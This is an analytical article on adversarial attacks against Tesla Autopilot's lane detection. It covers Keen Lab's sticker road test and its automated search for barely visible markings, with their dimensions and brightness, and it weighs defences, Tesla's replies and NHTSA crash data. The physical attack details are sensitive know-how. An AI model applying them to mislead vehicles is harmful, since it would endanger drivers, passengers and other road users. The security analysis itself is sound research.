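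The three squares in the digital test existed only in the image. For the road test, the lab reported using "some small stickers" and gave no number. Many news reports mixed up the two tests. Schrader (2019), in *You Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*, wrote that three stickers in the middle of an intersection were enough. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* has three stickers "over road markings", and Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* puts the three tiny squares on the road.

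Schrader also mentioned a similar result with red stickers, citing another news site. This claim probably comes from a diagram in the lab's report, which shows the stickers as red dashes. The stickers in the lab's video were white.

The 2019 report leaves out much of what an outsider would need to judge the test, including how fast the car was going, how far it strayed and how many times the lab tried. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, a paper published that July, describes the fake lane as not yet demonstrated in real driving conditions. That seems too harsh, since the lab had driven a real car across a real intersection.

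### Searching for the least visible marking

The lab gave more detail in *Too Good to Be Safe*, a paper it wrote with Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Pennsylvania State University for the USENIX Security conference in August 2021. Jing, Tang and colleagues automated the search for markings that a car would detect but a driver would overlook. They used the same car model and software version as in the 2019 report.

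Their method avoids the problem that the lab had with the wiper noise, because it searches only among markings that someone could actually put on a road. Eight numbers describe each candidate: its length, width and angle, its distance ahead of the camera and to the side, the increase in brightness, the number of markings and the gap between them. A standard camera formula then determines which pixels the marking would cover:

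u = Fₓ·X/Z + cₓ

v = cᵧ − Fᵧ·Y/Z

A program uses the camera's calibration and a marking's position relative to the camera to calculate where the marking would appear in the image. A marking twice as far away looks half as wide. The program brightens the pixels that the marking would cover and runs the image through Tesla's network. When it finds a marking that misleads the network, the researchers already have its size and position on the road in centimetres.

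The search tries to maximise this score:

S = visibility of the detected lane / visibility of the marking

The score is the visibility of the detected lane divided by the visibility of the marking. The lane's visibility is the network's confidence added up over all the pixels of the fake lane line, and the marking's visibility is the increase in brightness added up over all the pixels it covers. If the network detects no lane, the score is zero. Doubling the brightness a marking adds improves the score only if the detected lane becomes more than twice as visible. The formula is a rough substitute for what people notice, and Jing and colleagues did not test the markings on drivers.

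They compared PSO with four other search methods, and gave each of the five 30 candidates and 30 rounds:

- Beetle antennae search tests a point on either side of a candidate and moves towards the better one.
- Beetle swarm optimization combines beetle antennae search with PSO.
- Artificial bee colony sends more candidates to search near the high scorers and abandons positions that stop improving.
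- Simulated annealing tries random nearby positions and sometimes accepts a worse one, but less often as the search goes on.

PSO found the highest scores. Only artificial bee colony settled on a result sooner, and its result was much worse. PSO also did better than shrinking a large marking step by step. Reducing the width, then the length, and then adjusting the distance took 1,262 tests and reached a score of 369, while PSO reached 450 in 87 tests. The step-by-step method can miss good combinations because it fixes the width before trying other lengths and distances.

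One of the best markings was a strip 1 cm wide and 92 cm long, 13.65 m ahead of the camera and 2.33 m to its left. It made the ground brighter by only 12 on a scale from 0 to 255. The network detected no lane in the original image but a clear one after the researchers added the strip.

They repeated the search on images of five scenes, none of which had a detected lane on the side where they added the marking:

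| Scene | Width and length | Distance ahead | Brightness increase | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, bright ground | 1 × 117 cm | 15.30 m | 12 | 579 |
| Clean, bright ground with other objects in view | 5 × 59 cm | 13.37 m | 28 | 177 |
| Clean, dark ground with other objects in view | 3 × 72 cm | 12.53 m | 12 | 315 |
| Clean, dark ground in an underground garage | 1 × 133 cm | 11.68 m | 7 | 563 |
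| Dirty, bright ground with other objects in view | 1 × 83 cm | 10.14 m | 25 | 108 |

Long, narrow strips worked best, and the two scenes without other objects had by far the highest scores. A low score means that the attack needed a more visible marking for the lane it produced, not that the attack failed. The network still detected a strong fake lane in the low-scoring dirty scene.

The angle of the marking also affected the score. On the left side, straight markings averaged 466 and markings at 30 degrees averaged 268. This limits an attacker somewhat, because a line that leads a car out of its lane has to point away from the correct path.

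### The road test

Fooling a network does not always change what a car does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks made a vision component miss more than 70% of its targets but failed to affect the complete driving system. Such systems also track objects over time and plan a path, which can compensate for errors in individual images.

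Jing and colleagues first checked whether the car would detect real stickers. They used either one white strip, 1.5 m long and 1 cm wide, or two 40 cm strips placed 70 cm apart. They recorded 60 frames of the network's output as they drove from 15 m to 3 m away from the stickers. The car detected the fake lane in bright and dark surroundings, and a single strip worked best from 12 to 5 m away.

The stickers were probably easier to see than the best digital markings. The researchers used white ones because it is hard to make a sticker exactly 12 brightness levels lighter than the road.

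They then placed markings at a crossroads and let the car drive through with Autosteer on. On the approach, the car detected the centre line on its left. Just before the crossroads, it detected the markings as a lane and began to swerve. It then mistook the centre line beyond the crossroads for its right-hand line and continued in the oncoming lane, 5.1 m from its correct path. The car averaged more than 40 km/h, and nobody intervened.

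This is good evidence that a fake lane could get through all of Autopilot's software and steer the car. The paper gives no success rate over repeated runs, so it is unclear how often that would happen. The researchers tested one car at one crossroads, with software that was about three years old when the paper came out. They created fake lanes only where the car had detected none, and left attacks that change the shape of real lane lines for future work.

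*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) rates drawn lines as less effective than specially printed road patches but more serious, because they are easy to put down.

### Possible defences

In 2019 the lab suggested that cars should detect and ignore lanes that lead into oncoming traffic. Jing and colleagues later proposed several more specific defences but did not test any of them.

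The lane detection software could reject lines that are much smaller than real ones or that turn too sharply to fit the rest of the road. A 1 cm strip would be easy to exclude if the software could measure it reliably from 10 m away. But a strict rule might also reject real lines in poor condition, and an attacker who discovered the rule could look for the least visible marking that the software would still accept.

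Tesla could also train the network on images with fake markings, so that it learns to tell them from real lines. This would probably work best against markings similar to those in the training images.

Other defences would change how the car uses the network's output, without changing the network itself. The steering software could take account of oncoming vehicles and pedestrians, or compare the detected lane with data from radar, GPS or lidar, which measures distances with laser light. An attacker would then have to fool more than the camera. GPS would help only with a good map and an accurate position, since ordinary GPS can be wrong by several metres and the car in the road test was only 5.1 m off course.

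Finally, the car could warn the driver about a suspicious lane line, ask them to take over, and switch off Autosteer. The warning would have to come early, because the car in the road test began to swerve just before it entered the crossroads.

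## Were the sticker and wiper attacks a real danger?

Tesla did not dispute that the attacks worked. It argued that drivers would not encounter such conditions on the road, and could correct the car if they did.

According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla said that the wiper test, which used a TV in front of the windscreen, was neither a real-world situation nor a safety issue. Tesla added that its owner's manual described the automatic setting as a beta version, and that drivers could always control the wipers manually. This response is mostly convincing, because wipers that start in dry weather are mainly a distraction. An attack that kept them off in heavy rain would be more dangerous, but the lab did not report testing one. Tesla's weakest point is the beta label, since warning drivers that a function may be unreliable does not make it safer.

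Tesla said of the lane attack that the researchers had altered the car's surroundings, for instance by putting tape on the road, and that a driver should always be ready to take over. Tesla paid nothing for the report under its bug bounty programme, which offered up to $15,000 for a flaw, according to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*. A Tesla spokesperson still praised the "extraordinary amount of time, effort and skill" behind the report. Elon Musk tweeted "Solid work by Keen, as usual" on 1 April 2019, according to The Register (2019).

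The lab later sent Tesla details and videos of its automated search for markings that a driver would overlook. Jing and colleagues reported in 2021 that Tesla had confirmed the attack could change what a car did under Autosteer, but had again stressed that the driver should pay full attention. Tesla mentioned no plan for a fix.

### Would a driver have time to react?

Jing and colleagues thought drivers could not react in time to keep the car on course. They calculated that the car in their road test, at about 40 km/h, went 5.1 m off course in 0.918 seconds, while drivers need 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected.

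The 0.918 seconds fits a car that is already pointing 30 degrees away from its lane. At 40 km/h, or 11.11 m/s, such a car moves sideways at half its speed:

t = 5.1 / (11.11 × sin 30°) = 0.918 s

But the car had approached the crossroads in its lane, so it first had to turn. Starting from a straight heading, it would have needed this sideways acceleration to cover 5.1 m in the same time:

a = 2 × 5.1 / 0.918² = 12.1 m/s²

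Ordinary tyres on a dry road start to slide at a sideways acceleration of roughly 8 to 10 m/s². The car cannot have swerved as quickly as Jing and colleagues' account implies, so a driver would have had longer to react than they claimed.

How much longer depends on how sharply the car turned, which they did not report. In a firm turn, with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the car would move 5.1 m sideways in about 1.8 seconds. A driver who reacted in 1.20 to 1.35 seconds would act before then, but the car would already have moved 2.2 to 2.7 m. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a Model S has only about 0.75 m on either side, so most of the car could be in the next lane before the driver reacted, and steering it back would take more time.

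Tesla's reply is therefore only partly right. An alert driver could probably stop the car from continuing down the oncoming lane, but might not be able to keep it from entering that lane. A driver with both hands on the wheel would do better, because they might feel the swerve before they saw it.

### Do drivers pay enough attention?

Tesla's argument also assumes that drivers watch the road. CyberScoop questioned this assumption in 2019, citing a Tesla driver whom California police had arrested the year before for allegedly falling asleep drunk at the wheel.

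The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later gathered much more evidence. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes between 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

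| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

The investigators also had data on how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged.

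NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did a lot of the driving but little to keep drivers involved, which made Tesla an outlier among the carmakers it compared. Another document from the investigation described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot to improve the warnings to drivers. The company acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances for a system that needs constant supervision.

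These figures cannot show how often drivers are inattentive, because they leave out every case in which a driver took over in time. A swerve is also easier to notice than a stationary obstacle, since the driver can feel it. But many of the drivers in these crashes had five seconds or more to react and still did not respond in time, and a fake lane would probably give a driver much less time.

Overriding Autopilot was not always as easy as Tesla suggested. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering, unlike the other makers' systems the agency tested, and that Autosteer then switched off. In 55 crashes, the driver seemed to have switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the car crashed within five seconds. A driver who pulled a Tesla away from a fake lane would likewise have had to keep steering while the car maintained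 its speed.

Tesla's statement that it had never seen a customer affected by the lab's research is weak evidence, because Tesla does not learn of every crash. It mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. If a driver corrected a swerve in time, Tesla might have no reason to look for stickers. The lack of known victims could also mean that nobody has tried the attack.

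### What if there is no driver?

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi that has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026) notes that passengers cannot take control in an emergency.

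Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that by November the Cybercab was also running in Dallas, and Tesla's Model Y taxis were serving six other cities in Texas and Florida. The taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still had drivers supervising them because of California's rules.

In early September, Tesla announced that its taxis had driven a million miles unsupervised (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On 2 December, it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles without specifying whether these included supervised ones (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). The two figures are therefore not directly comparable.

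Tesla's argument that a driver can override the car does not apply to a Cybercab, but its argument that someone would first have to tamper with the road still does.

The lab tested a Model S with software from 2018, so its results don't show whether a Cybercab would follow a fake lane. Tesla's taxis rely on cameras alone, while ABC News notes that its competitors Waymo and Zoox also use radar and lidar. Tesla's taxis therefore have fewer independent ways to check a suspicious lane line, although their cameras can also see oncoming cars and the road's layout.

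US regulators were also looking into dozens of incidents in which a Tesla went through a red light or travelled on the wrong side of the road while its partly automated driving software was in use. These incidents suggest that Tesla's newer software can also steer into the wrong lane, though they were not reported as sabotage.

### Why not simply repaint the road?

A year before the sticker report, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked a similar question about stop signs in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They pointed out that an attacker could just put a bag over a sign or knock it over, instead of making the tiny changes many researchers had imagined would cause a self-driving car to misread it. The simpler attacks require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light and from any angle. They looked for a real product that an attacker could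 fool only with an undetectable change, and found no compelling example.

The same reasoning applies to lanes. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could paint a bold false line, cover the real one or leave an obstacle in the road. None of this requires buying a Tesla and breaking into its Autopilot computer to search for the best marking.

A thin strip does have some advantages over a bold line. People would probably notice a bold line and report it, but a 1 cm strip might stay in place for weeks and mislead only cars that detect it as a lane. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less visible attack may last longer and be easier to deny. But an attacker who cannot hide the change can still use a visible one.

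The lab looked for markings that a driver would overlook, because an attentive driver might intervene. Cruder attacks are more dangerous when the target is a driverless taxi. The attacker has less need to search for inconspicuous markings and could use wider and brighter ones, since only passengers, passers-by and road crews might notice them and respond.

### An adversarial example or a design flaw?

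Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err, so a line of stickers qualifies however visible it is. Many other researchers use the term only for small changes to an input that the model would otherwise handle correctly. The lab's faintest digital markings also fit this narrower definition, but the white stickers in its road tests are a borderline case.

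The lab called its findings "potential product defects", but Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, told FreightWaves that it had not found a bug in the software or a limitation of the hardware. He compared the altered road to a booby trap, and thought it would be extremely difficult to decide how much tampering a car should be able to handle.

Dans has a point about the lane detection. Jing and colleagues said the attack worked because the network was too sensitive. Some of that sensitivity is useful, since a less sensitive network would also miss more real lines that are worn.

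The steering is harder to defend. The car drove into the oncoming lane because no other part of its software overruled the false line. This design flaw could also matter in ordinary driving, where old paint left after roadworks or a bright seam in the road could look like a lane line. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that the designers of self-driving cars have to plan for errors in sign detection even without attackers, because stop signs can blow over or be missing.

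### Do such attacks work on other systems?

In 2021 a team led by Takami Sato at the University of California, Irvine, tested a road patch that looked like dirt against OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people can install in ordinary cars. Because the software is public, the team could use the network's internal weights to design the patch. In 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives, the attack succeeded more than 97.5% of the time and took 0.903 seconds on average.

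This is close to Jing and colleagues' 0.918 seconds but more plausible, because a car needs to move less than a metre sideways to start leaving its lane. Sato's team compared it with a driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds, about twice the figure Jing and colleagues used. Sato's team also measured a success rate, which the lab did not report, but relied mainly on recordings and simulation, whereas the lab drove a real car over real markings.

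In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues used a projector to show cars objects that were not there, and tested the method on Tesla's lane detection. Jing and colleagues objected that this works only in the dark and that a driver can easily notice it. Both limits are real, though Jing and colleagues had an interest in stressing the drawbacks of a competing method. But a projector leaves nothing on the road once someone switches it off, and a driverless taxi has no driver to notice the projection.

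The most direct test of whether academic attacks work on cars people buy involved traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four car models by some of the best-selling brands in the United States. They designed the altered signs using publicly available neural networks and tested them on the cars, whose software they could not inspect.

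They tested 30 combinations of sign, attack method, public network and car, and 28 had no effect. That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor reproduction probably doesn't explain the gap, since the reproduced attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on the academic networks. But one function in the commercial systems was fooled every time, even by an attack that had originally succeeded less than 20% of the time against unfamiliar networks.

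Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. Once these cars detect a sign, they typically remember it until they have passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to fool the car at every moment when it could detect the sign, while an attacker who wants to create a false one has to succeed only once. If the car has n independent chances to detect a sign and the attack works with probability p each time, the overall chances of success are:

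hiding a real sign = pⁿ

creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten camera frames, an attack that hides a sign 90% of the time would hide it in all ten in only 35% of cases, while an attack that creates a false sign 10% of the time would create at least one in 65%. This is a simplification, because real camera frames are not independent. When Wang and colleagues took the cars' memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

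The lab also found it easier to create a lane than to erase one. The reason may be different, because a car continuously updates its estimate of a lane and has no obvious need to store a single false detection until it has driven past the spot.

The 6.67% figure is better taken as a warning to anyone who hopes to reuse the lab's markings on another make or a newer Tesla. It doesn't estimate how often the sticker attack would work on the lab's own Model S, because the lab searched for markings on the same network it then attacked. An over-the-air update can change the network, and an attacker would then need access to the new software to repeat the search. Without that access, an attacker could put down stickers and watch what the car does. Jing and colleagues considered this too laborious for finding markings that a driver would overlook, but finding a more visible marking might take far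 fewer attempts.
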